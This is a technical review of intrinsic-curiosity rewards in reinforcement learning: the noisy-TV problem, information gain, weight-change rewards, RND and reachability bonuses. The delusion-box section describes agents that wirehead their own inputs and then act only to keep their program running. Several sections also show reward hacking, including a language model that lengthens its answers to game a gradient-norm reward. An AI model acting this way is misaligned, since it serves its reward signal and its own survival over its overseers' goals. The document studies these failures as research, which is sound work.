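Viteri and colleagues find similar problems with three other rewards in small environments of their own. One is higher when the agent's actions and their results are less predictable. The agent can read an unknown bit or jump at random to one of two uninformative states. Reading the bit has only one possible result in any given world. Entropy is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so the best policy reads the bit only a third of the time. Another reward is higher when the agent spreads its visits more evenly over states, and the best policy never reads the bit.

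Under the worst-case definition, the agent that plays on the alarm machine never makes up for skipping inspection, but on average it nearly does. After ten silent alarm steps, it assigns a probability of only about 0.1% to a later ring, and it is usually right that none will come. Its error, averaged over the worlds and weighted by their starting probabilities, shrinks to zero, so playing only delays its learning. If play mode also cut off the alarm signal, the loss would be permanent on average too, and a patient agent maximising prediction error would still play.

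### Knowledge-seeking agents

Theorists had already seen that agents built to seek surprise are drawn to noise. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world. This first version seeks observations it considered improbable. In a deterministic world that is the same as seeking information, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, because the agent is unsure what it will see only if it is unsure which world it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that agents that seek surprise and agents that seek information both eventually act optimally in computable deterministic worlds. In a world with randomness the two behave differently, and noise distracts the agent that seeks surprise.

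Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. They proved that the resulting agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids traps it can't escape, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. In toy experiments, the agent behaved as the theory predicted.

On the alarm machine, an agent maximising information gain inspects under every discount factor between 0 and 1, because the inspection result immediately gives it one bit about the alarm and the display gives it none. Without a discount, the agent has no reason to prefer inspection, because every policy yields two bits in total over an infinite run. An agent that plays gets the same two bits more slowly, by listening.

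### Three bits can earn more than four

The four rewards in the next example all measure how much an agent's beliefs change. Let *q* be the probability the agent gives to a world before an observation, and *p* the probability afterwards. Three of the rewards are sums over all worlds: the absolute reward sums |*p* − *q*|, the Hellinger reward (√*p* − √*q*)², and the Brier reward (*p* − *q*)². The fourth is Bayesian surprise, whose average is the information gain. Orseau and co-authors proposed the absolute and Hellinger rewards in their 2013 paper.

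There are 16 equally likely worlds, each labelled by four bits. At the start, the agent chooses between seeing all four bits at once and seeing the first three, one per step. If it chooses to see the first three, it can never see the fourth bit.

The absolute reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the worlds. If the agent sees all four bits at once, the probability of the true world rises from 1/16 to 1, and the other 15 fall from 1/16 to 0. The total change is 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. If it sees one bit, half of the remaining worlds double in probability and the other half drop to zero. Each half contributes 1/2, so each bit earns 1, and three bits seen one at a time earn 3.

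For the Hellinger reward, the square root of the true world's probability rises from 1/4 to 1, which contributes (3/4)² = 9/16. The other 15 worlds contribute 1/16 each, so the total is 24/16 = 1.5. A single bit gives a reward of 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and three of them give about 1.76.

| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
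| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

With the absolute and Hellinger rewards, the agent earns more by learning less. Only steep discounting changes this, since the agent still chooses the three bits if the discount factor is above about 0.56 for the absolute reward or 0.85 for the Hellinger reward. The absolute reward for a single update can never exceed 2, however much the agent learns, so without discounting even two bits shown one at a time, which earn 2, beat all four shown at once.

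Unlike on the alarm machine, the loss here is permanent on average as well as in the worst case, because the agent can only guess the fourth bit and is wrong half the time. This doesn't contradict what Orseau and co-authors proved about predicting the outcomes of actions not taken. Viteri and colleagues explain that the guarantee covers only what the agent can still do, and after it chooses the three bits, no remaining action reveals the fourth. The definition used by Viteri and colleagues also counts the opportunities the agent gave up at the start.

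### Telescoping rewards and the forget-and-relearn cycle

Information gain ranks the two options correctly because its rewards telescope. On average, each reward equals the fall in the same quantity, the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, so the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added up, as in potential-based shaping. The agent therefore can't raise the total by taking a longer route to the same beliefs.

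The Brier reward, which is the squared change in belief, also telescopes in expectation. A Bayesian's current belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold after the next observation, so the expected squared change equals the expected rise in the sum of squared probabilities. When these rises are added over several steps, the intermediate values cancel. Absolute and Hellinger changes don't cancel in this way, so the agent gets more reward by reaching the same belief in several steps.

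The same difference applies to a learner's error. Signed learning progress adds up to the first error minus the last, but the sum of absolute changes is the whole distance the error travels, up and down. Suppose a learner has an error of 0.2 on some task, forgets the task until its error is 0.8, and then relearns it:

| What the agent earns for | Forgetting | Relearning | One cycle | 100 cycles |
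|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvements only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Absolute change | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 120 |

After 100 cycles the learner is exactly as good as it was at the start. Setting negative progress to zero avoids punishing the agent, but it is also enough to give each cycle a positive total reward.

Discounting doesn't make the cycle profitable under signed progress. If $e_n$ is the error after *n* updates, the discounted sum equals

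$$\sum_{n\ge 0}\gamma^n(e_n - e_{n+1}) = e_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{n\ge 0}\gamma^n e_{n+1}$$

The last term is a weighted average of all later errors, so the agent does best to lower its error early and keep it low. With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts with an error of 0.2 and alternates between forgetting and relearning at every step earns about −0.3, while one that does nothing earns 0.

This cycle follows from the formulas rather than from observing a trained agent. To exploit it, an agent would need a way to make itself forget. An exact Bayesian learner can't do this, but a neural network often loses an old skill when it trains on something else, so an agent that chooses its own training data could exploit the cycle by alternating between two tasks. The cancellation also depends on measuring error on the same test throughout. If the agent can switch tests whenever its error stops falling,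 it can be rewarded for improving on each test and leave before any later decline is counted.

Bayesian surprise loses its protection in the same way if the learner isn't an exact Bayesian. Suppose a flawed learner's belief in some claim swings from 20% to 80% and back. The learner is equally uncertain at both points, so the swings don't reduce its uncertainty. But the KL divergence between the two beliefs is 1.2 bits in each direction, so the learner earns 2.4 bits of reward each time its belief swings there and back.

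### Compression progress

Schmidhuber extended learning progress from prediction to data compression. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*, the agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of it. Data that the agent can describe briefly counts as beautiful, but beauty the agent already knows is boring. The reward is for improvement, and *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) defines how interesting something is by how fast the agent's ability to compress it improves. If C(m, h) is the length of the description that compressor *m* gives of the stored history *h*, then

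$$r_t = C(m_{t-1}, h_t) - C(m_t, h_t)$$

The agent measures the old and new compressors on the same data, so the reward measures only the effect of the update. True noise has no shorter description, so the agent gets no reward from it in the long run.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) presents an objection that it credits to Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small number, the seed, into a long string of digits that looks random. An agent with limited computing power can't compress the string, so storing a million bits of it takes about a million bits. If the agent then finds the seed, it can replace the string with the program and the seed, which together might take a few thousand bits. It earns a huge reward for compressing uninteresting data. An agent with a computer could do this as often as it liked by storing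 the output first and looking at the seed afterwards.

The objection depends on the agent's limited computing power. Viteri and colleagues consider a compressor without that limit, which always finds the shortest description. In their example, one of two buttons reveals an unknown bit about the world, the other returns a coin flip, and every later observation repeats the first. The compressor doesn't know which button is which, and the data from the two look alike, so the savings can't depend on which button is informative. They prove that in at least one of the two possible arrangements of the buttons, some policy with the highest possible total reward presses the coin-flip button. The proof doesn't cover every optimal policy, and it may fail if the compressor knows the arrangement.

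Compression progress doesn't always telescope either, because the stored history grows between updates. Viteri and colleagues construct a description language in which the compressor earns at least one unit of reward at every update after the first, even though the observations never change again. In another language the total stays finite, so a designer would have to check the language as well as the reward.

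### The delusion box

So far, the agent's observations have always come from the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gave agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent control its own inputs directly. The paper compared an agent that maximises reward, one that pursues a goal, one that tries to predict its inputs and one that seeks knowledge.

The reward-maximising agent reads its reward from its inputs, so it would set them to whatever signals the highest reward, regardless of what happened outside the box, as the LessWrong entry *delusion box* explains. After that, it can lose only its ability to keep running. Ring and Orseau conclude that under reasonable conditions this agent acts exactly as if its only task were to survive, by which they mean keeping its program intact. Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one behaved completely as expected.

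An agent that chooses its own inputs already knows what they will be, so it learns nothing about the world from them. But this protects only an agent that seeks information. If the box could also produce static, it would work as a noisy TV. An agent rewarded for surprise would stay inside, while one rewarded for information gain would leave once it had learned how the box worked.

The agent also needs to know that the box exists. If none of the possible worlds it considers includes a device that fakes inputs, it will treat the fake inputs as evidence and may count them as knowledge. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a related solution, defining the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its inputs. This has the same weakness, because the model has to be accurate. The paper's example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer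 and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

### When information gain ranks policies correctly

Viteri and colleagues also prove a positive result for cases where the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each a positive probability. If one policy explores strictly better than another, it also has a strictly higher total information gain. If some policy lets the agent find out everything it could under any other policy, the policies with the highest total information gain are exactly the ones that do so. The same guarantee holds for the Brier reward.

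The proof works because, with finitely many worlds, a small average error means a small error in every world. If the least likely world has probability *a* and the average error is ε, the error in any single world is at most ε/*a*. In the four-bit example *a* is 1/16, so an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in any world. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds with ever smaller probabilities, so a small average error doesn't limit the error in the worst world.

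A reward that telescopes is also less dangerous when a designer adds it to a task. With 16 equally likely worlds, the agent starts with four bits of uncertainty, so its total expected information gain is at most four bits under any policy. If the bonus has weight β, the agent can lose at most 4β in expected task return by pursuing it. With a prediction-error bonus, only discounting limits the total reward from a noisy TV. Caron and colleagues prove a related result, that bonuses based on information gain fall to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment works.

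The positive theorem doesn't cover discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, four bits that arrive after 30 steps are worth about 2.96 bits now, so an agent forced to choose between those and three bits immediately would take the three and never get the fourth.

In some environments, no policy lets the agent learn everything. For example, the first action might reveal one of two bits and permanently hide the other. In such environments, the reward can only determine which information the agent gives up.

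The theorem also assumes that the agent has the right list of possible worlds and updates its beliefs exactly. Practical methods meet neither condition. For example, VIME, a 2016 method for deep reinforcement learning, approximates the agent's beliefs with a neural network, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

Viteri and colleagues construct a score that ranks policies correctly even with infinitely many worlds, by adding up a policy's errors in faking a long list of other histories. But no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy. A policy could run a computer program in the background and read an unknown bit only if the program stops. This policy explores well if the program stops and badly otherwise, so an algorithm that could compute the score could also decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The problem arises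 only when a policy can put off reading the bit indefinitely, so it doesn't rule out useful scores for tasks with a time limit.

Viteri and colleagues tried two simplified versions of the score on 22 small problems with four or eight worlds each, computing the best policies instead of training agents. A policy passed one of their tests if its five-step history could reproduce each of six fixed three-step histories with an error of at most 0.02. The policies that maximised the Brier reward passed on 10 problems, those for information gain on 8 and those for the count-based reward on 5, while choosing actions at random passed on 4. The two simplified scores did best, with 14 and 16. However, the researchers designed these comparisons after looking at the problems. In an earlier benchmark of ten problems, for which they had fixed the success criteria beforehand, a similar score tied with the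 Brier reward on five problems and lost to it on the other five.

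## Experiments that reward changes in a learner's weights

Viteri and colleagues proved guarantees for information gain, but these require exact belief updates, which neural networks can't make. Weight change takes much less computation to use as a reward. Linke and colleagues compared it with 13 other intrinsic rewards in a setting simple enough to show how the agent behaves under each one.

### A testbed with one state

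The agent is always in the same state and chooses between several actions. Each action draws a number from its own source, called a target, and a separate learner for each target tries to estimate its mean. The main problem has four targets:

- One is constant, at a value between −50 and 50.
- Two are pure noise, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- One drifts. Its value takes a random step with a variance of 0.1 at every time step, whether or not the agent samples it.

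A sensible agent would learn the constant quickly, sample the noise until it had a good average, and then spend most of its time on the drifting target, because it is the only target whose estimate goes out of date.

Linke and colleagues scored each run by how far the estimates were from the true means, averaged over all four targets. The agent never sees this score, so it can earn high rewards while its estimates are poor. They ran about 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings 200 times each, and reported the settings with the lowest error for each reward. The results therefore show each reward at its best. A designer who didn't know the true means couldn't tune the settings this way.

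### What each target pays

Each learner has a single weight *w*, its estimate of the mean. As before, each sample moves the weight by the step size α times the error δ, so the reward is α|δ|. The rewards below come from this formula, not from the experiments.

If the step size is fixed at 0.1 and the target is normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, every sample moves the weight a tenth of the way towards a random number, so the weight never settles. It varies around the true mean with a variance of α/(2 − α), or 0.053, and a standard deviation of 0.23. The error also includes the noise in the next sample, so its variance is 1.053. Its average absolute value is about 0.80 standard deviations, or 0.82, which makes the average weight change 0.082. Over 10,000 steps the weight moves a total of about 819 units, but if the estimate was right at the start, it usually finishes within about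 0.23 of where it began.

A constant target 10 units away gives a reward of 1 for the first sample, and each later reward is 10% smaller than the one before, for a total of 10. The agent gets the same total from the noise in about 122 steps.

| Target, step size 0.1 | Reward per step | Total in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, variance 1 | 0.082 | 819 |
| Drifting, variance 0.1 per step | 0.058 | 579 |
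| Constant, 10 units away | falls to 0 | 10 |

The agent even gets more reward from the noise than from the drifting target, where it has something to learn. This holds for any fixed step size above 0.05, which is the drift variance divided by twice the noise variance. But the drifting target moves further away while the agent ignores it, so the next visit gives more reward. With a step size of 0.1, the two give equal reward if the agent visits the drifting target every other step. An agent rewarded for weight change should therefore keep switching between the noise and the drifting target, and spend more of its time on the noise when the step size is larger.

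### Results with a fixed step size

In the experiments, an agent rewarded for weight change oversampled the noisy targets when the step size was fixed, and its error on the drifting target stayed high or grew. The agent also oversampled the noisy targets when the reward was an approximate version of Bayesian surprise or, as expected, squared error.

Four rewards led the agent to the drifting target. One is expected error, a running average of the signed errors, in which positive and negative errors from noise cancel out. Another, Unexpected Demon Error, divides this average by the usual spread of the errors. The other two measure how much the learner's estimate varies and how fast that variation changes.

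These successes depended on tuning. Error derivative, a version of learning progress, is the absolute difference between the average squared errors in two time windows. Of the 12 combinations of window settings that Linke and colleagues show, only one led to the right behaviour.

The agent's choices could also look right while its learners did badly. In a second problem, the targets swapped roles after 50,000 steps. With Unexpected Demon Error and a step size of 0.0078, the agent's choices came closest to the ideal, but its error was 1.376. With a step size of 0.25, its choices looked worse, but its error was only 0.313. A slow learner lags far behind a drifting target, which makes the reward for that target high, so the agent chose it for the wrong reason.

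### Learners that shrink their own updates

A learner can avoid chasing noise by taking smaller steps when its steps don't help. The simplest way is to average all the samples so far, using a step size of 1/*n* for the *n*th sample. On noise, this learner's weight travels about 8 units in 10,000 steps instead of 819. But its step size also shrinks when the target is drifting, so it eventually can't keep up.

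To handle both kinds of target, Linke and colleagues built their introspective learners with Autostep, a method from 2012 that adjusts the step size after every sample:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \min\big(\alpha\, e^{\kappa\,\delta h / n},\ 0.5\big)$$

Here *h* is a running average of recent errors, κ sets how fast the step size can change, and *n* is a slowly fading record of the largest recent value of |δ*h*|. If the new error has the same sign as the recent ones, the estimate is lagging and the step size grows. The step size shrinks if the sign has flipped and stays the same if the error is zero. Noise flips the sign often, because after the weight moves towards one random sample, the next sample tends to be on the other side.

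Dividing by *n* keeps the exponent between −κ and κ. With κ = 0.01, the step size can change by only about 1% per sample, so cutting it from 0.5 to 0.005 takes at least 461 samples. During that time, noise still produces reward by changing the weights. Agents with Autostep did stay with the noisy targets longer at the start than the best agents without it.

After that, rewarding weight change worked. The step size on the noisy targets fell, the error on the constant target went to zero, and the agent mostly chose the drifting target.

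| Reward | Favoured target, fixed step size | Favoured target, Autostep | Error, Autostep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | noise | drifting | 0.108 |
| Unexpected Demon Error | drifting | drifting | 0.109 |
| Uncertainty change | drifting | drifting | 0.110 |
| Error derivative | drifting, with varied runs | nearly even | 0.124 |

Squared error did worst, at 0.292. Expected error, which had worked with a fixed step size, now led the agent to choose almost evenly between the targets.

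Autostep improved accuracy more than the choice of reward did. It roughly halved the overall error, while weight change beat error derivative by only 13%, even though error derivative sampled the targets almost evenly. Weight change was barely better than the next two rewards. Its practical advantage is that it has no settings of its own, and Linke and colleagues found that it worked across a range of values of κ.

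A harder problem with eight targets showed clearer differences between the rewards. Two targets were constant, three were noisy and two drifted. The last stayed still for 200 steps on average and then jumped by about 10. All the learners used Autostep. The agent rewarded for weight change learned to favour the three moving targets, and its error was lower than that of every other agent, including one that chose at random. The agent rewarded for Bayesian surprise chose the jumping target almost every time, and its error was higher than that of the random agent.

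### From Bayesian surprise to weight change

Linke and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using weight change. If a learner's belief is a normal distribution with mean *w* and a fixed variance σ², its Bayesian surprise is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(w_{t+1} - w_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Weight change would then measure the same thing as Bayesian surprise, without the learner having to maintain a full distribution. But when a Bayesian learner estimates a constant mean, the variance of its estimate and its step size both shrink as it gets more data. If both are fixed, the "surprise" from noise never fades.

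The formula squares the weight change, but the reward uses its absolute value. Linke and colleagues justify the absolute value with another distribution, the Laplace, and give its KL divergence as *d*/*b*, where *d* is the distance between the two means and *b* is the scale. The correct value is *d*/*b* + e<sup>−*d*/*b*</sup> − 1. For small updates this is close to *d*²/(2*b*²), so it also depends on the square of the change.

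The difference matters for the total reward, as in the earlier example where three bits earned more than four. These totals are derivations, for a noisy target whose mean the learner has right at the start and a constant target 10 units away:

| Learner and reward | Noise, 10,000 steps | Constant target |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.1, absolute change | 819 | 10 |
| Step size 0.1, squared change | 105 | 5.3 |
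| Step size 1/*n*, absolute change | 8.2 | 10 |
| Step size 1/*n*, squared change | 2.0 | 100 |

Rewarding the squared change in weights caps the total reward from noise only if the learner's step size also shrinks. For a learner that averages its samples, and so takes smaller steps over time, the squared changes from noise add up to at most 2 on average, however long the agent watches, while the sum of the absolute changes grows slowly without limit.

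Linke and colleagues tested a version of Bayesian surprise that allows the variance to change. As printed, its formula uses the full base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the variances, whereas the KL divergence uses half the natural logarithm. The result can therefore be negative, unlike a KL divergence. Linke and colleagues attribute the reward's poor result with eight targets to wrong assumptions about how the targets are distributed, but the formula may have contributed too.

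### Is the learner at fault?

Linke and colleagues conclude that researchers should build better learners and keep the rewards simple. They argue that if a system can detect that a learner is fitting noise, and can reduce the reward to compensate, the learner could use the same information to stop fitting it. Their experiments support this argument, since changing only the learner moved the agent from the noisy targets to the drifting one.

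Part of the claim is true by definition, though. An introspective learner stops changing its weights when there is nothing to learn, so a reward for weight change stops too. The important practical question is whether designers can build such a learner for harder problems.

McLeod, Lo and colleagues tried this in *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2022), using a T-shaped maze with four goals. Two goals gave a constant signal, one gave a noisy signal and one gave a drifting signal. For each goal, the agent had to learn how much signal it would collect by going there, and its only reward was the total weight change of its learners. They tested two kinds of learner, both with a step-size method from the same 2012 paper as Autostep. One kind learned each prediction directly. The other split each prediction into where the agent would go and what signal it would find there.

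The agent eventually went mainly to the drifting goal, as it should, when it used split learners, but kept returning to the noisy goal when it used direct learners. Adapting the step size was therefore not enough, but switching to split learners solved the problem without any change to the reward. This is probably because splitting the prediction turns the noisy signal back into a simple averaging problem, like the one in Linke and colleagues' testbed.

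Common methods for adapting step sizes can make things worse. In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) studied RMSProp, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients (the direction and strength with which an error pushes on the weights). They gave it a noisy, drifting target and changed the speed of the drift every 50,000 steps. The best step size rises from 0 with no drift to about 0.91 with the fastest drift. RMSProp instead cut the step size as the drift sped up, because faster drift causes larger errors. IDBD, the 1992 method from which Autostep descends, tracked the best step size accurately.

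The RMSProp rule also implies that if the errors are normally distributed around zero, the weight moves by about 0.8 times the learning rate per step, however large the errors are. A noisy target and a drifting one then give about the same reward. Linke and colleagues report that RMSProp gave results similar to Autostep's, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

IDBD is sensitive to the scale of the targets. When Degris and colleagues changed that scale from 0.1 to 10, the best setting for IDBD shifted by five orders of magnitude. Autostep's division by *n* should prevent this, because if all the errors grow a hundredfold, δ*h* and *n* grow by the same factor. *MetaOptimize* (2024) broadens IDBD into a general framework for tuning step sizes and other settings. It cites Degris and colleagues on the weaknesses of the common methods, so it isn't independent evidence of those weaknesses.

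Even a perfect learner can be rewarded for learning something useless to its task. At Autostep's maximum step size of 0.5, the drifting target yields a reward of about 0.15 per step indefinitely, nearly twice what a learner with a fixed step size of 0.1 gets from noise. Linke and colleagues count this as success because their score includes the drifting target. But suppose that a robot's task is to sort parcels, and the drifting target is the position of a cloud outside the window. Following the cloud requires continual learning, so the learner's updates rightly stay large, and the robot keeps watching the cloud. The fault lies in the reward, which is given for learning whether or not anyone needs the result.

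### Weight change in deep networks

In the one-state testbed, the weight is the estimate, so a change in one is a change in the other. In a deep network, the weights can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one such unit:

$$f(x) = v \cdot \max(0,\, u x)$$

If you multiply *u* by 10 and divide *v* by 10, the output is the same for every *x*. Starting from *u* = *v* = 1, this changes the weights by 9 + 0.9 = 9.9, so a learner rewarded for weight change would receive 9.9 without learning anything. The same rescaling works for whole layers of ReLU units.

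Ordinary training is unlikely to exploit this directly. Rescaling doesn't affect the error, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and plain gradient descent with small steps hardly moves along it. The more practical problem is that the reward for the same improvement depends on how the network is scaled. To raise *f*(1) from 1 to 1.01, a network with *u* = *v* = 1 can increase both weights by 0.005, for a total change of 0.01. A network with *u* = 10 and *v* = 0.1 only needs to raise *v* by 0.001. The first network earns ten times as much reward, even though both start with the same function and make the same correction.

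The training algorithm also matters. Most deep networks train with Adam, which Linke and colleagues suggest as one way to make large learners introspective. Adam averages recent gradients and divides the average by their recent size:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{g}}$$

Here η is the learning rate, *m* is a running average of the gradients and *g* is a running average of their squares. With the usual setting, each new gradient counts for a tenth of *m*. If the gradients are independent noise with standard deviation *s*, then *m* has a standard deviation of *s*√(0.1/1.9), or 0.23*s*, while √*g* is close to *s*. The noise cancels out:

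- The root-mean-square move is 0.23η per step.
- The average absolute move, which is what weight change rewards, is 0.18η.

A gradient that always points the same way moves the weight by the learning rate, η, per step, so pure noise produces almost a fifth as much reward as the most consistent learning possible. Making the noise a hundred times weaker doesn't change this, unless the gradients become so small that a constant Adam adds for stability dominates the update. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a million weights, noise would produce a reward of about 180 per step. These results are derived for an idealised case, but they agree with what Degris and colleagues observed on a small problem, where Adam behaved like RMSProp and failed to distinguish a weight that should stay fixed from one that should change.

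Measuring the distance between the starting and final weights would still reward noise. After 10,000 steps of such noise, each weight has moved a total of about 1,800η and, if nothing pulls it back, typically ends up about 100η from where it started. Lowering the learning rate over time, as engineers often do, shrinks the rewards for noise and real learning by the same factor.

### Choosing training tasks by growth in the weights

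Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, tested related rewards on deep networks. Their agent doesn't move through a world. It chooses which task a network should train on next, and its reward is a measure of how much the network gained from the last batch. One of these measures, L2 gain, is the growth in the squared size of the weights:

$$r = \lVert \theta' \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

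Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the update. The formula rewards making the weights larger, although Linke and colleagues describe it as a reward for making them smaller. Graves and colleagues reasoned that a network needs larger weights to store more information. They combined the reward with a penalty on large weights, so that the weights would grow only when the data justified it. They found the reward unreliable without the penalty.

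The results varied by task. In the repeat-copy task, the network reads a sequence and must reproduce it a given number of times. The task has 169 versions, and the goal is to master the longest. Choosing versions by L2 gain was much worse than choosing them at random. Graves and colleagues concluded that growth in the weights is not a reliable sign that a network has become more complex.

On artificial text, however, L2 gain worked well. The agent could choose between 11 sources, from nearly random letters to highly structured text, and quickly moved to the most structured one. So a reward based on weights can keep an agent with a deep network away from noise, at least when a penalty shrinks weights that don't help.

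L2 gain telescopes, so a network can't raise the total by moving its weights back and forth, although Graves and colleagues weakened this protection by rescaling and clipping the rewards. L2 gain still failed on repeat-copy, which shows that a telescoping reward can measure the wrong thing. For example, rescaling the small ReLU network above would raise its squared size from 2 to about 100 without changing its outputs.

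They also showed that noise can inflate a reward for improvement. Prediction gain is the fall in a network's error on a batch after it trains on that same batch. For small steps of plain gradient descent, its average is

$$\text{prediction gain} = \text{true progress} + \alpha \cdot \text{variance of the gradient}$$

You can check this with the one-state learner. Suppose its estimate of a noisy target is exactly right, the noise has variance 1, the step size is 0.1 and the loss is half the squared error. After an update, the error on the sample falls from δ to 0.9δ, so the loss on that sample falls by 0.095 on average. But the update has also moved the estimate away from the right answer, which raises the expected loss on a new sample by 0.005. The agent therefore gets an average reward of 0.095 even though its estimate has become slightly worse. If it measures the gain on a fresh sample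 instead, the average reward is −0.005, which matches the true change in expected loss.

Graves and colleagues therefore tested a version that uses a fresh sample. It gives the right average but varies more from step to step. The biased version often did at least as well, and it was the most consistent signal for networks trained in the usual way. The approximation that rewards the squared size of the gradient directly was among the worst on repeat-copy. Noise is most harmful when some tasks are much noisier than others, because the agent can then raise its reward by choosing the noisier ones.

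### Rewarding small gradients

In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead reward a language model for answers that would change its weights as little as possible. Their aim is to train the model on problems without knowing the correct answers. The model writes eight answers to each problem. The method calculates the gradient that training on each answer would produce, and ranks the answers by the size of that gradient. The answer with the smallest gradient earns a reward of +1, and the one with the largest earns −1.

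This avoids the noisy TV, because an answer that would change the weights a lot earns less. The model also can't gain by seeking out easy problems, since the ranking compares only answers to the same problem. But Wen and colleagues found that a model can exploit the reward by writing longer answers. They average the gradient over an answer's tokens (words and word fragments). In a longer answer, more of the tokens' gradients cancel out, so the average is smaller even if the answer is no better. The typical gradient size was about 180 for answers of 250 tokens and 90 for answers of 1,000. When they trained a model on this raw signal, its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

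Multiplying the gradient size by the square root of the length removed almost all of the difference. With this correction, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of maths problems rose from 42.6% to 69.8%. Training the same model with the correct answers raised it to 67.1%. A 3-billion-parameter model improved on maths about as much as it did when trained with the correct answers. But its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 36.9% to 32.7%, while training with the correct answers raised it to 38.2%.

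The correction removes the advantage of length, but the reward still doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. If a model gives every token of an answer a probability of 1, the gradient is zero, the smallest possible, even if the answer is wrong.

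## Experiments with a source of endless randomness

The noisy targets in the one-state testbed were plain numbers, any of which the agent could sample at any time. A noisy TV creates the same problem in a world the agent has to explore. Schmidhuber described the problem in 1991, but it remained mostly a thought experiment until 2018, when researchers began building the TV into test environments.

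Burda and colleagues put a TV in their nine-room maze as a source of randomness. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stand still, and they gave it an extra action that switched the TV to a random channel. They calculated the prediction-error reward with two kinds of features, one from a network with fixed random weights and one from a network trained to predict the agent's own actions, and tested each with and without the TV.

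Burda and colleagues show the slowdown only as learning curves, so the length of the delay is hard to state. Some agents eventually reached the goal consistently, so a TV can delay an agent without stopping it permanently. Perhaps the reward from the TV was large enough to distract agents from searching, but too small to outweigh the goal once they had found it.

### Changing what the agent predicts

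Between 2017 and 2023, researchers proposed the repairs described in this part and the next two. These repairs are now mostly baselines, older methods that a new one has to outperform.

Pathak and his co-authors' 2017 method, usually called ICM, uses the squared error in predicting features φ as its reward. A second network infers the agent's last action from these features. ICM fails on a TV with a remote control because of how it computes φ. Each φ comes from a single image, so the second network can detect a button press only by comparing the φ of two images. The features therefore have to include some information about which channel is on, which the agent can't predict.

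In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) gave the agent in a version of Mountain Car an extra control that freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers. With ICM-style features, the agent explored 86% less of the space of positions and speeds when it had this control.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took the future out of the prediction problem. Their method, RND, feeds the current observation to two networks. The first, *f*, has random weights that never change, and the second, $\hat f$, learns to copy its output:

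$$r_{int} = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The copy is inaccurate on unfamiliar observations, so the reward measures novelty. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, random outcomes, a model too weak to represent the answer, and training that fails to find the best model. They argue that RND removes random outcomes and weak models as causes, because the right answer is a fixed function of the observation and a network of the same kind can represent it.

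That argument doesn't cover randomness in the observation itself. Every frame of static is a new *x*, so the reward fades only when the copy is accurate on static in general. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested this on a grid where half the cells always show the same picture and the other half show a new random picture at every visit. When RND received the pictures, the agent's share of time in the unchanging half fell from 22% early in training to 1% at the end. When RND received only the agent's position, the share at the end was 53%, because positions recur even in the random half.

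### Rewarding distance from memory

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) reward an agent for observations that take effort to reach. Changing a TV's channel takes one step, so a new channel shouldn't count as novel.

They train a network on pairs of observations to judge whether one lies within about five steps of the other. During an episode, the agent keeps a memory *M* of up to 200 observations. The network compares the current observation with each of them, and C(M, x) summarises the results as a number between 0 (far from everything in memory) and 1 (close to something in it). The bonus is

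$$b = \alpha\,\big(\beta - C(M, x)\big)$$

If the bonus is high enough, the observation joins the memory. At the end of the episode the memory is empty again.

To test the method, Savinov and colleagues covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a TV. The agent had two minutes in a random maze and earned 10 points each time it reached the goal. In one version the TV showed new static at every step, and in another the static changed only when the agent used a special action.

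| Bonus | No TV | Static at every step | Static on an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Prediction error (ICM) | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Reachability, network trained with the agent | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| True number of map cells visited | 56.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

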